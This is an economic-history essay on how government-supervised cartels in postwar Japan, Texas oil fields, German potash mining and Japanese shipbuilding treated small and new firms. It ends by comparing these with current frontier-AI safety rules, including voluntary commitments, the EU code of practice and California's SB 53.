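From 1953, companies in a slump could apply to the Fair Trade Commission, which enforced the Antimonopoly Law, to form a recession cartel. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* (Yoshikawa 1983) lists three conditions for approval: the product's price had to be below its average cost of production, much of the industry had to be struggling to stay in business, and the companies had to be unable to solve the problem by becoming more efficient. Members of an approved cartel could limit their output, sales, capacity or prices.

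The commission could also approve rationalisation cartels, in which companies cooperated on matters such as technology, quality or raw materials. Iyori (1973), in *Cartel and Concentration Trend in Japan*, lists one in which eight steelmakers agreed from 1955 to 1972 on how much scrap iron to buy and what to pay for it. The commission often published a cartel's terms and the names of its members, and held a public hearing if an outsider complained. Companies outside a cartel did not have to follow its terms.

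Most cartels relied on separate laws for particular kinds of business. By 1973 about 40 of these exemptions covered small firms, exporters, insurers, shipping lines, fruit growers and many others. A trade association or group of companies normally applied to the ministry responsible for its industry, which supervised the cartel. Ohata and Kurosawa report that two-thirds of the laws required the ministry to get the Fair Trade Commission's consent. About half also let the government control firms outside the cartel.

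The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also organised output cuts without any exemption. It first did this in 1952, when the price of cotton yarn was falling, by recommending that the major spinning mills produce no more than 150,000 bales a month between them and suggesting a maximum for each. Officially this was advice to individual companies and not a cartel, but in most of the well-known cases the companies had asked for the advice. The Fair Trade Commission resented the practice, and in 1964 the ministry agreed that companies should generally apply for recession cartels instead. Iyori's figures reflect the change.

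| Year | Recession cartels | Output cuts advised by officials |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6 | 33 |
| 1962 | 2 | 12 |
| 1965 | 18 | 1 |
| 1972 | 13 | 0 |

The new procedure was more open, but the supervisors had their own interest in the outcome. Many officials left government in their early fifties for well-paid jobs in the industries they had regulated. Upham (1996) points out in *Privatized Regulation* that price wars and bankruptcies threatened those jobs. By custom, one of the Fair Trade Commission's five members came from MITI, and the governing party sided with the ministry in major disputes between the two agencies.

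### A thousand cartels, most of them small firms'

Japan had virtually no legal cartels in March 1952. The number peaked at 1,079 in 1966 and was still 976 in March 1972. By Iyori's count, 776 of those 976 were cartels of small and medium-sized firms, and 177 were export cartels, many of which also consisted of small firms. The other 23 included the recession and rationalisation cartels of big business.

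Yoshikawa gives much larger totals for 1953 to March 1982, of 19,762 cartels under the special laws and 265 under the Antimonopoly Law. These totals probably include a long-lived cartel once for every year it lasted, since 19,762 over 29 years is about 680 a year.

A manufacturer generally counted as small if it had fewer than 300 workers or no more than 50 million yen in capital, so a family workshop and a fair-sized factory could belong to the same cartel. Barbers, beauty parlours and laundries also counted as small firms and had 123 cartels between them.

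The small firms' cartels lasted longer than those of big business. Most recession cartels ended within a year, whereas at least 457 of the small firms' cartels were more than five years old in 1972. They could also be harder to escape, because many of the laws for small firms let the government regulate every business in the trade, while members of a recession cartel had no legal power over outsiders. A newcomer could therefore be bound by rules that other small firms had written.

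This is very different from the Review Board's account of the American codes, in which the largest companies took control. But big business may still explain why the small firms wanted cartels. Ohata and Kurosawa describe many of these cartels as political compensation for firms whose suppliers were large companies with cartels of their own. If a spinners' cartel adds 5 yen to the cost of the yarn in a piece of cloth, and a weavers' cartel adds 5 yen to the price of the cloth, the weaver is no better off than before and the customer pays 5 yen more.

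Japan's restrictions also differed from those in the American codes, where price rules had been far more common than quotas. In 1963 the Fair Trade Commission examined Japan's manufacturing cartels and the major output cuts that officials had advised. It found 402 separate restrictions, excluding agreements on export goods. Of these, 158 limited plant and equipment, 119 limited quantities and only 10 limited prices. Such rules constrained firms that were trying to grow more than firms that sold at a discount.

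The legal cartels disappeared gradually. Those of small firms were gone by the early 1990s, and the last recession cartel was approved in 1989.

Parliament repealed the provisions for recession and rationalisation cartels in 1999. By then only about 20 exempted cartels remained, nearly all in insurance and transport.

### Past output or present capacity

In July 1965 the six largest steelmakers agreed to limit their output to 90% of its level between October 1964 and March 1965, and then asked MITI to endorse the plan (Miwa and Ramseyer 2002, *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*). The effect of such a rule depends heavily on the choice of base, even though applying the same percentage to everyone makes it look even-handed. In this invented example, two rules cut an industry to the same total of 1,080 tons a month.

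| Mill | Output in base period | Capacity now | Quota at 90% of past output | Quota at 60% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 1,000 | 1,200 | 900 | 720 |
| Growing | 200 | 400 | 180 | 240 |
| New | 0 | 200 | 0 | 120 |

When quotas are based on past output, the established mill runs at 75% of its capacity, the growing mill runs at 45%, and the new one has to close. When they are based on present capacity, all three run at 60%. The established mill therefore gets 180 more tons under the past-output rule, while the growing mill loses 60 and the new mill loses 120.

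A rule based on capacity gives companies that expect it a reason to build plant they don't need. This may be why so many Japanese cartels restricted equipment as well as output.

Cuts to capacity can also favour established firms. In 1978 and 1983, parliament passed laws that let companies in declining industries agree to scrap plant. Suppose each mill has to scrap a quarter of its capacity. An established mill that can make 1,200 tons but sells only 900 would lose no sales, while a growing mill that sells all 400 tons it can make would lose 100 tons of sales.

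### Firms that refused to cooperate

In cotton spinning, newcomers could survive outside the rules. In the 1950s spinners had to register their spindles with the government, and MITI allocated foreign currency for importing raw cotton according to the number of spindles each firm had registered. Unregistered firms could not legally spin cotton and got no currency. But Miwa and Ramseyer found that the ministry never effectively enforced the ban. Hundreds of tiny firms bought cotton on a resale market, and by 1961 they were producing nearly 15% of the industry's output. They presumably paid more for cotton than registered firms did, so the system could still have put them at a disadvantage.

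Idemitsu, by contrast, was a large and fast-growing oil refiner. It left the industry's trade association, the Petroleum Federation, in 1963 after objecting to production limits. In early 1966 the federation wanted MITI to make Idemitsu comply. MITI pleaded and negotiated with Idemitsu but did not threaten to punish it. By September MITI had dropped the limits, and Idemitsu rejoined the federation. Its success is weak evidence of what a small refiner could have achieved.

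Tokyo Steel, a minimill company, had a longer fight. Minimills melted scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from iron ore. In the 1960s most of Japan's minimills were independent family firms, much smaller than the companies with blast furnaces. The minimills' capacity grew by 60% between 1972 and 1974. MITI had previously tried to keep the big steelmakers from buying them up, but now encouraged the big steelmakers to form ties with them and control their expansion.

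Upham, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Noble, says the ministry supported cartels and mergers among the minimills over the next two decades. It arranged loans for firms that cut production and pressed trading companies not to undercut the cartel's prices. In 1977 three of the nine remaining firms outside the cartel reportedly joined after the ministry offered them permission to build new capacity later, which would be valuable only if officials could restrict other firms' expansion.

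Taro Iketani and his son Masanari, who ran Tokyo Steel in turn, refused to join. When the ministry was urging capacity cuts to raise prices, the company lowered its prices. It had modern equipment and no debt, so neither its rivals nor the ministry could put much financial pressure on it. The established companies even offered it the chair of the trade association.

Tokyo Steel also had allies in the Fair Trade Commission, leaders of the construction industry and some members of the governing party, who opposed giving MITI the power to bind outsiders. Parliament left that power out of the laws for declining industries, and Tokyo Steel remained independent. But in each slump a few more of the other minimills gave in and formed ties with a major steelmaker, and by the late 1980s Tokyo Steel was the only holdout.

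The minimills are probably the best Japanese evidence that a supervised cartel could strengthen an industry's largest companies. But many of the firms that gave up their independence had borrowed heavily to expand, and some might have failed in an open market. Tokyo Steel, which had also begun as a marginal producer, won because it had become rich.

Money also mattered in trucking. Masao Ogura, the president of Yamato Transport, one of Japan's largest freight companies, said that the Ministry of Transport rejected applications for new routes whenever an existing carrier objected. Yamato sometimes offered to divide the market with the objector, or paid for the right to the route. It sued the ministry three times and got its licence within a year each time. But according to Ogura, an applicant could wait up to five years for a court to hear such a case. A small haulier would have found it much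 harder to pay for such a long dispute.

### Lions Petroleum

Taiji Sato had less financial backing. He started with a single filling station, bought surplus gasoline cheaply from refiners and undercut the dealers tied to those refiners. His company, Lions Petroleum, grew into a chain. According to Upham, who draws on Sato's memoir, rival station owners cut his hoses, contaminated his tanks and physically attacked him. They also sent dozens of drivers to buy 500 yen of gasoline each, pay with a 10,000-yen note and demand full service.

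Sato wanted a supplier that Japan's refiners did not control. Gasoline cost much less abroad, and the law allowed him to import it if he notified MITI, although the ministry discouraged imports. He gave notice on 3 December 1984. An official objected that imports would undermine the national policy of supporting domestic refining and keeping kerosene cheap for heating. Sato replied that he had a legal right to import. Three days later he announced that he was importing 3,000 kilolitres from Singapore to sell at 10% below the prevailing price.

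The tanker reached Kobe on 28 December, and the gasoline went into storage to await customs clearance on 7 January. On 4 January the manager of Sato's bank came to his office and told him in tears that the bank could no longer lend to a company that went against national policy. The Ministry of Finance had apparently advised banks against such loans. Without credit, Sato could not pay the customs duty.

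Sato went to MITI, signed a promise not to import gasoline and asked the ministry to find a buyer for his cargo. Nippon Oil, whose president also headed the refiners' association, bought it. The ministry and the association insisted on calling the cargo naphtha, a different oil product, so that officially no one had imported gasoline.

Sato soon found new lenders and tried again. Upham reports that a contract for 4,500 kilolitres from the Philippines collapsed after the Japanese government threatened to delay foreign aid. A Chinese shipment due in June 1985 never arrived. MITI officials later claimed privately that Sato had never seriously intended to import gasoline and was trying to extract a payment from the refiners. Rumours circulated that he had sold the refiners some of his stations at inflated prices. But even if he was bluffing, the authorities took the threat seriously and changed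 the law to stop anyone else from trying.

Parliament passed the new import law in December 1985, and it took effect the following month. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Japan's refiner/marketers headed for big shakeout after deregulation*, an importer now had to have:

- facilities to make the same products from crude oil if imports stopped
- enough storage for an emergency stockpile of crude
- equipment to correct the quality of imported fuel

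Each condition had a plausible justification in a country with almost no oil of its own, but together they meant that only a refiner could import gasoline. Sato would have had to build a refinery, and the industry already had too many. MEED's *New rules, same old oil dependence* (1996) put the number of companies holding this monopoly at 29.

MITI presented the law as a liberalisation, which was partly true. Imports rose to about 11% of gasoline demand by the 1988 financial year, but fell below 3% by 1994. The refiners decided how much to import, and they had little reason to bring in fuel that would undercut their own.

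The law lapsed on 1 April 1996, but prices had started falling in 1994, when the government disclosed that it would not renew it. The average price of a litre of gasoline fell from 122 yen in January 1994 to 105 yen in May 1997, a drop of about 25% excluding tax, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Japan's Refiner/Marketers Continue To Grapple With Downstream Deregulation* (1997). The timing suggests that the law had been keeping prices up, though its end cannot explain the whole drop, because Japan also had far too many filling stations.

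The law that blocked one small company also protected thousands of others. In the mid-1990s, three-quarters of Japan's filling-station companies had only one station, and refiners used the profits from high prices to support dealers that were losing money. Analysts expected as many as 20,000 of the country's 60,000 stations to close. Some of the strongest new competitors were big supermarket chains. When one chain, Daiei, opened its first station in Matsumoto, local prices fell by more than 10 yen a litre.

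The supermarkets had faced another barrier. Since 1977, anyone registering a filling station had needed a certificate from a gasoline supplier, and suppliers refused to give the supermarkets one because they feared a price war. The government had let companies decide whether to admit a newcomer even though they stood to lose from its arrival.

### Did the ministry or the cartels make much difference?

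Miwa and Ramseyer think historians have greatly exaggerated MITI's power. They argue that Japanese voters did not want officials to run the economy, so politicians rarely gave officials the means to do it. The ministry had few subsidies to offer and often had no legal way to punish a company that ignored its advice. Their examples include Sumitomo Metals, which defied its steel quota in 1965 and won most of what it wanted, and Sanko Steamship, which stopped taking government loans in the 1950s and became the fastest-growing company in its industry.

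The courts also restricted the ministry. In 1980 the Tokyo High Court convicted twelve oil companies of fixing prices, although they argued they had been following the ministry's guidance. It also ruled that the Petroleum Federation's production quotas were illegal, but acquitted the federation because it had reason to believe they were lawful.

Yoshikawa, citing the Fair Trade Commission's own history, reports that in 1952 MITI threatened to cut the raw cotton quota of any mill that exceeded its recommended output. All the mills complied. Miwa and Ramseyer therefore go too far when they write that, to their knowledge, MITI had never even threatened to use its control over imports to enforce an unrelated policy before the steel dispute of 1965. By 1963 the government had lifted restrictions on 92% of imports, so the ministry had lost much of this leverage by the time Sumitomo defied it.

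The Lions case is also evidence against the view that the government was powerless. Officials had no legal grounds to stop Sato's first cargo, yet he lost his credit within weeks of announcing it. Upham's conclusion is more moderate than the view Miwa and Ramseyer attack. He thinks informal pressure worked as long as most companies profited from cooperating, but often failed against a determined outsider. Parliament had to pass the import law because another importer might have found a foreign bank to lend to him.

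These cases suggest that informal pressure was most dangerous to firms that depended on credit. Sato needed a loan to clear his cargo through customs, while Tokyo Steel had no debts and could ignore the ministry for decades. Small firms are not always in debt, but they are less likely than large ones to have a second bank or the money for a long lawsuit. The ministry might therefore have been able to stop a filling-station owner even though it could not control Sumitomo Metals.

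A cartel can harm small firms even when the officials supervising it are weak. Miwa and Ramseyer say that in the steel dispute MITI was only enforcing an agreement the companies had made among themselves. If they are right, the large steelmakers had even more control than the usual account implies.

Cement producers did much of their own enforcement. From 1984 they had a legal cartel to reduce capacity, but it gave them no right to keep out imports. Upham recounts that they still got trucking companies to refuse foreign cement, followed trucks to find out who was buying it, and cut off supplies to concrete companies that bought it. South Korean and Taiwanese producers had won only 0.3% of the market in 1984, and the Japanese producers then offered to share the market with them. MITI helped the Japanese producers by making the tests for imported cement stricter.

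The economist David Weinstein is among those who doubt that the cartels had much effect on the economy as a whole. His *Evaluating Administrative Guidance and Cartels in Japan* (1995) covers the years from 1957 to 1988. Many cartels were short-lived, and members could cheat. Even Sato had always managed to buy gasoline from refiners whose interests he threatened. Ohata and Kurosawa add that cartels lost much of their force as Japan opened to imports and domestic materials prices moved closer to world prices.

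A small average effect would make it unlikely that cartels ruined small firms across the economy, but it would not rule out serious harm in industries such as gasoline and cement, where companies could keep imports out. Ohata and Kurosawa also find that legal cartels tended to keep companies from leaving declining industries, although the policy was meant to help those industries shrink. Some of the survivors were presumably small firms that would have closed under open competition.

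## State-run cartels that protected small producers

From the early 1930s to the early 1970s, the Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency with three elected members, limited how much oil each well in the state could produce. Its quotas favoured small producers over large companies such as Humble and Gulf. Smaller or newer producers also probably fared better under a 1910 German law on potash mining and Japan's shipyard closures of the late 1970s than they would have under the steel code, which gave companies votes based on their sales.

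### Oil that moved underground

When a driller punctures an oil reservoir, the pressure around the well drops and oil flows towards it, including oil from under neighbouring land. American law gave the oil to whoever brought it to the surface, so a company that waited could lose its oil to the company next door. Companies therefore drilled and pumped as fast as possible, which wasted the natural pressure that pushes oil up. In the 1920s the Federal Oil Conservation Board estimated that competing drillers recovered only 20 to 25% of a field's oil, while slower production could recover 85 to 90%.

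Libecap and Wiggins (1984), in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, show why large and small companies disagreed about slowing down. In a simplified version of their model, pumping one more barrel a day raises the average cost of a barrel by c, because it lowers the pressure. A company with a share s of the field's total output Q makes the most profit when

p = C + s × Q × c,

where p is the price of a barrel and C is what the company spends to produce one. If an extra barrel adds 50 cents to costs across the whole field, a company with 60% of the output bears 30 cents of that and has a reason to hold back. A company with 1% bears half a cent and keeps pumping.

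Small companies also depended more on their neighbours' oil. In the East Texas field, seven firms with 94 acres between them produced 50,000 barrels a day, or about 500 barrels an acre, when the average for the field was 10.

The large companies wanted limits, but they needed the small ones to comply. Libecap and Wiggins compared five oil fields discovered between 1926 and 1930. They measured each field's concentration as an equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the firms' shares. A field with two equal firms scores 2, and a field where one firm has 90% and ten others have 1% each scores about 1.2.

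| Field | Equivalent number of equal firms | Were output limits effective? |
|---|---|---|
| Yates, Texas | 1.9 | Yes, by private agreement within two months |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | At first, but small newcomers broke them and the state stepped in |
| Hendrick, Texas | 10.0 | Only under state control |
| Seminole, Oklahoma | 14.0 | Only under state control |
| East Texas | 64.6 | Only under military occupation in 1931 and federal controls in 1933 |

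### A quota for every well

States could base quotas on acreage, past output or the number of wells. Large companies preferred acreage because it stopped small ones from relying on oil that drained from neighbouring land. Quotas based on past output would have kept every company's share fixed. Small companies preferred quotas per well because they could produce more oil by drilling more wells.

Companies in the Yates oil field had privately agreed to divide output by acreage, but in 1928 they asked the Railroad Commission to enforce their limits because they feared an antitrust prosecution. The state's rule based half of each quota on wells, and companies promptly drilled 51 new ones at a cost of $750,000. The change in the rule suggests that officials were more generous to small producers than the industry's leaders had been, although several more companies had also arrived at Yates by then.

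East Texas was a much bigger problem. Small firms held 85% of the leases there, and by early 1933 the field had more than 1,000 firms and 10,000 wells. The commission's first limits, in April 1931, had so little effect that the governor sent in troops in August. In September the commission allowed every well 225 barrels a day, however little land its owner had.

Over the next year and a half, companies drilled an average of 110 wells a week. To hold down the field's total output, the commission kept cutting the quota, which had fallen to 37 barrels by December 1932. A firm that had started with one well now needed six to produce nearly as much as before, and the five extra wells cost $130,000, at $26,000 each.

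Small firms drilled more densely. By February 1933 the 24 largest companies had one well for every 14 acres, and the others had one for every 9. With the same quota for each well, the smaller firms were allowed to produce about 56% more oil per acre than the 24 largest.

Even so, the small firms fought the quotas in the legislature and the courts. Libecap and Wiggins found more than 50 firms that had sued over the rules or broken them, and only one was among the 24 largest. Four of those 24 told the legislature they would support any bill to limit output, whatever its quota formula.

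The quota system favoured the small firms, but they objected to it because they preferred unlimited pumping. A body like the Review Board, holding hearings in East Texas, would have heard many small producers say that the big companies were behind the controls. The producers would have been largely right, but the body would have been wrong to conclude that the quota formula served the big companies.

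### Weak wells and monthly allowances

Texas law also protected pumping wells, which cost more to run because they no longer had enough pressure to flow by themselves. The law allowed each one to produce 40 barrels a day, so wells that couldn't produce more than that were in effect exempt from the cuts. The argument for the exemption was that owners who could sell only a few barrels might permanently plug their weak wells, leaving behind oil that nobody would find worth drilling for again. The exemption was also popular because many people owned weak wells.

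In East Texas, once the ordinary quota fell to 37 barrels, a pumping well was allowed to produce more than one that flowed freely. To qualify for the higher limit, owners spent $3,500 a well on pumps they didn't need.

The quotas became much harder to evade after 1933, when the federal government used the Recovery Act to stop companies from shipping above-quota oil across state lines. The Supreme Court struck down this use of the Act in January 1935, but Congress passed a replacement the following month.

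According to *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* (Libecap, 1989), the federal Bureau of Mines forecast national oil demand each month and divided it among the states. The Railroad Commission then announced how many days wells could produce. If it permitted 15 days in a month, a well with an allowance of 100 barrels a day could produce 1,500 barrels that month, though in practice companies ran their wells for part of every day.

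The exemption made the most productive wells absorb most of any cut. Suppose exempt wells produce 40,000 barrels a day and all the others could produce 120,000. If the state limits total output to 100,000 barrels, the others can produce only 60,000, half their capacity. If demand then falls by a fifth and the state lowers the limit to 80,000, the exempt wells still produce 40,000, while the others must cut their output by a third, to 40,000.

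Libecap concludes that the cartel raised and stabilised oil prices, but politics shifted production from low-cost to high-cost producers. In *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (2001), Libecap and Smith add that this shift reduced the cartel's total profits. If the largest members had run the cartel for their own benefit, they would have had little reason to shift production this way. But not all high-cost producers were small, and a large company with many old wells could also use the exemption.

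### Potash and the newcomer's quota

Before the First World War, Germany had almost a monopoly on the world's potash, mineral salts that farmers use as fertiliser. The mines formed their first sales syndicate in 1888. Tosdal (1913), in *The Kartell Movement in the German Potash Industry*, describes how quotas became difficult to allocate under the 1904–1909 agreement as the number of mines grew. Negotiations to renew it failed in 1909.

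The Schmidtmann group, which had mines at Sollstedt and Aschersleben, sold potash to American buyers on the night the syndicate's agreement ran out. According to *Salz- und Kali-Bergwerke*, a chapter in a German company handbook of 1914, these sales threatened the syndicate so much that the government and parliament intervened. Their law of May 1910 limited sales, fixed prices and gave each mine a share of the market. *Reichsgesetzblatt 1910*, the Werra-Kalibergbau-Museum's catalogue entry on the law, calls the result a compulsory syndicate. *Die deutsche Kaliindustrie*, a monograph of 1929, explains that officials could reduce the quota of a mine that broke the law's wage rules.

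The law also gave new mines a quota, which made sinking a shaft much less risky. In an invented example, 50 mines share sales of 1 million tons equally, so each sells 20,000 tons. Each spends 200,000 marks a year maintaining its shaft, or 10 marks a ton. If 50 more mines open and claim equal quotas, each mine sells 10,000 tons and spends 20 marks a ton on its shaft, but total potash sales do not rise. More mines may open as long as the official price covers the higher cost. An established company could also sink a second shaft to claim another quota, so new shafts did not always mean new competitors.

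Germany did end up with far too many shafts. According to museum-digital, an online catalogue of museum collections, the government issued an ordinance in 1921 to reduce the surplus, and by 1933 the industry had closed 125 of its 229 shafts. The 1910 law was only part of the cause. Tosdal reports that capacity was already growing before 1909, and demand was also rising, with sales increasing from about 160 million marks in 1911 to about 173 million in 1912. Germany also lost the Alsatian mines to France after the war.

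The law had let newcomers in, but the shafts that later closed tended to have smaller quotas. The 125 closed shafts were 55% of the total but had only 42% of the quotas, so on average each had about 60% as much quota as a shaft that stayed open. When a shaft closed, its quota could pass to another mine.

### Larger cuts for larger shipyards

Japan built about half the world's new ships in the early 1970s. The 1973 oil crisis destroyed the market for tankers, and new orders for Japanese yards fell by almost 90% between 1973 and 1978. In July 1978, an advisory council recommended that the industry dispose of about 35% of its capacity. The transport minister drew up a plan, and the shipbuilders it covered had to comply, according to the transport ministry's own account, *Shipbuilding industry urged to improve its structure* (MLIT).

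The large companies wanted everyone to make the same percentage cut, while the smaller ones argued that the large ones could withstand larger cuts. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described this dispute in a 1982 report. The smaller companies largely got their way. Oga's 2022 study of how Japan bought up shipyard land, *1970 年代後半の日本における造船用地の買収政策*, gives the same required cuts as the GAO, along with each group's capacity and results.

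| Group of shipbuilders | Firms | Share of capacity before | Required cut | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majors, such as Mitsubishi | 7 | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Medium-sized, mainly independent | 17 | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| Medium-sized, mainly linked to the majors | 16 | 8% | 27% | 32% |
| Small | 21 | 4% | 15% | 12% |

The effect on market shares was modest. The majors' share of capacity fell from 58% to about 56%, and the 21 small firms' share rose from 4% to just under 6%. The majors also kept some of the benefit, because many of the medium-sized firms with a 27% target were their affiliates.

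The averages also don't show what happened to individual firms. Companies had to scrap whole berths or docks, and the 21 small firms had only 22 between them, so most could not cut 15% without giving up their only large berth. Oga reports that some medium-sized companies formed joint schemes with weaker, smaller shipbuilders and counted the closure of the smaller yards towards their own cuts.

Nine yards were in such poor shape that a public association bought their land and equipment for 36.8 billion yen. The owners used the money for expenses such as severance pay and had to stop building large ships at those yards. The seven major shipbuilders got no government aid, but they had to guarantee the association's loans. The remaining shipbuilders in the scheme paid the association 1.3% of the price of every new ship.

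### What gave small producers influence

Texans elected the Railroad Commission, and an oil company's sales gave it no votes. The voters included landowners who earned oil royalties and the owners and workers of hundreds of small firms, and many Texans were hostile to the major companies. By contrast, only steel companies could vote on the steel code, and the largest had the most votes.

Small producers needed more than numbers to gain protection. America's independent cinemas were also numerous and organised, but they won only limited concessions from a code authority on which the major studios held most of the seats. In Texas and Germany, officials had the final say over quotas. In Japan, two industry associations worked out the details of the closures, and the transport ministry enforced them. Small shipbuilders also had help from prefectures with shipyards, which lobbied the national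 government together from 1976, although Oga could not establish whether this directly changed national policy.

Newcomers who drilled a well in Texas or opened a mine in Germany had a claim to a quota. Japan's plan restricted new shipyard facilities, so it protected existing small firms but did not help new ones enter. The steel code banned members from building new furnaces and reserved nothing for newcomers.

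These producers could also do damage that most small firms cannot. An oilman with ten acres could drain oil from under his neighbour's land, whereas a small steel mill that undercut U.S. Steel might take some of its customers but could not take ore from its mines. At Seminole in 1927, companies with 73% of the wells voted to restrain drilling, and three of the four opponents had only two of the field's 447 wells, yet the companies could not limit output effectively until the state intervened. Libecap and Wiggins therefore see small producers' generous quotas as concessions that large companies made to win them over, rather than simply as favours from politicians. In Germany, one group's sales to America nearly wrecked the syndicate. The Japanese government feared that failing shipyards would ruin their suppliers and whole towns.

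### The cost of keeping them in business

Protecting small oil producers was expensive. A congressional committee reported in 1939 that the quota rules had helped cause 23,000 unnecessary wells to be drilled in East Texas. At $26,000 each, these cost almost $600 million. Engineers told the committee that 3,000 wells could have drained the field. The economist Morris Adelman estimated in 1964 that the quota system was adding $4 billion a year to the cost of producing American oil. A rule can therefore treat small firms generously without serving the public.

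Limiting total output did have benefits. Libecap and Wiggins cite a comparison of 20 fields in four states. Fifteen years after discovery, fields discovered before the controls were producing 8.6% of their peak output on average, compared with 73.9% for fields discovered later. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because limiting output also lowers the peak. They also cite an industry estimate from the late 1940s that quotas in four states saved 100,000 wells a year, worth $10 billion. The $10 billion figure is hard to believe, since all the crude oil the country produced in 1948 sold for about $5 billion.

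Libecap and Wiggins argue that it is unfair to compare the Texas system with an ideal one, because small firms would not have accepted limits without generous quotas. This is persuasive for Hendrick, where the state based half of each quota on wells to reduce opposition from small firms. It is less persuasive for East Texas, where small firms got the formula that suited them best and still broke the rules until the federal government intervened.

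The cheapest solution was unitization, in which one company operated a whole field and shared the profits. By 1947, companies had fully unitized only 12 of about 3,000 American fields. They had to agree on each tract's value, which was hard to estimate. State law also affected adoption. According to MacDonald's *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization Legislation*, Texas adopted the most restrictive unitization law of any major oil state, and Oklahoma the most liberal.

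Japan's support for smaller shipbuilders probably wasted less than East Texas's support for small oil producers, because part of it paid shipbuilders to close, whereas a small producer in East Texas got more oil only by drilling another well. The association resold the nine yards' land for about 22.6 billion yen, about 14 billion less than it had paid for the land and equipment together, before counting interest and any money from selling the equipment. Buyers turned the sites into industrial estates, housing and a waste plant, among other things.

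## Government-backed AI safety rules already in force

Officials in Texas, Germany and Japan set limits on each producer's output. Governments have so far asked much less of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Current rules mostly require or encourage these companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. But leading companies helped shape several of the rules, and complying with some requirements would cost a small developer a far larger share of its income than it would cost Google.

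### Voluntary promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed, and so did much smaller firms such as Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each company chose its own level, and no official could punish it for breaking its promises. Several missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework.

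Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a private industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to the Forum's work. At its launch the Forum defined frontier models as those exceeding the abilities of the most advanced existing ones, so a start-up could hardly join before catching up with the leaders. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats from people misusing them, and worrying new capabilities. Outsiders may therefore learn of a new kind of attack later than members. The agreement covers safety information and does not set prices or output.

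Britain and the United States each have an institute that tests models by agreement with the companies. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it evaluates models from major developers before release, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The British institute also began without legal power to demand access. A start-up with no agreement avoids the work of testing, but it also misses free help from government experts and a result it could show to worried customers.

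In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design another voluntary scheme. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to trusted partners, which the government and the developer would choose together. The order bars officials from using the scheme to create a mandatory licence. Officials finalised the scheme in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The secrecy could favour companies that already deal with the government, because newcomers cannot easily find out what officials will expect.

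The most recent American arrangement is an accord that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), requires each company to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee these measures. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies will hire the auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

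The accord has little supervision. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. He also said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it. Under the steel code of 1933, officials could attend the directors' meetings and read their records. But that code bound even companies that had never signed it, whereas a start-up can ignore the accord. That could change because, according to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

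### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to comply with it. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups took part. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers got special workshops with the drafters. The industry still had less control over this code than the steelmakers had over theirs in 1933.

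The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. Small companies may use simpler procedures, but low revenue does not exempt a developer whose model exceeds the threshold.

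Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, along with small firms such as Germany's Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The richest companies were on both sides, so the list of signatories is not evidence that they had agreed on a code to burden small companies.

Meta gained less from refusing than a company gains by staying out of a voluntary cartel, because the Act still applies to Meta and it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

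### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The legislature said it was following principles from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose leaders came from universities and research institutions rather than a trade association. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a large company cannot avoid the full duties by training models in a small subsidiary.

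| Duty or penalty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Same |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Normally every three months |
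| Let staff report dangers anonymously inside the company | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty for breaking the reporting and safety rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

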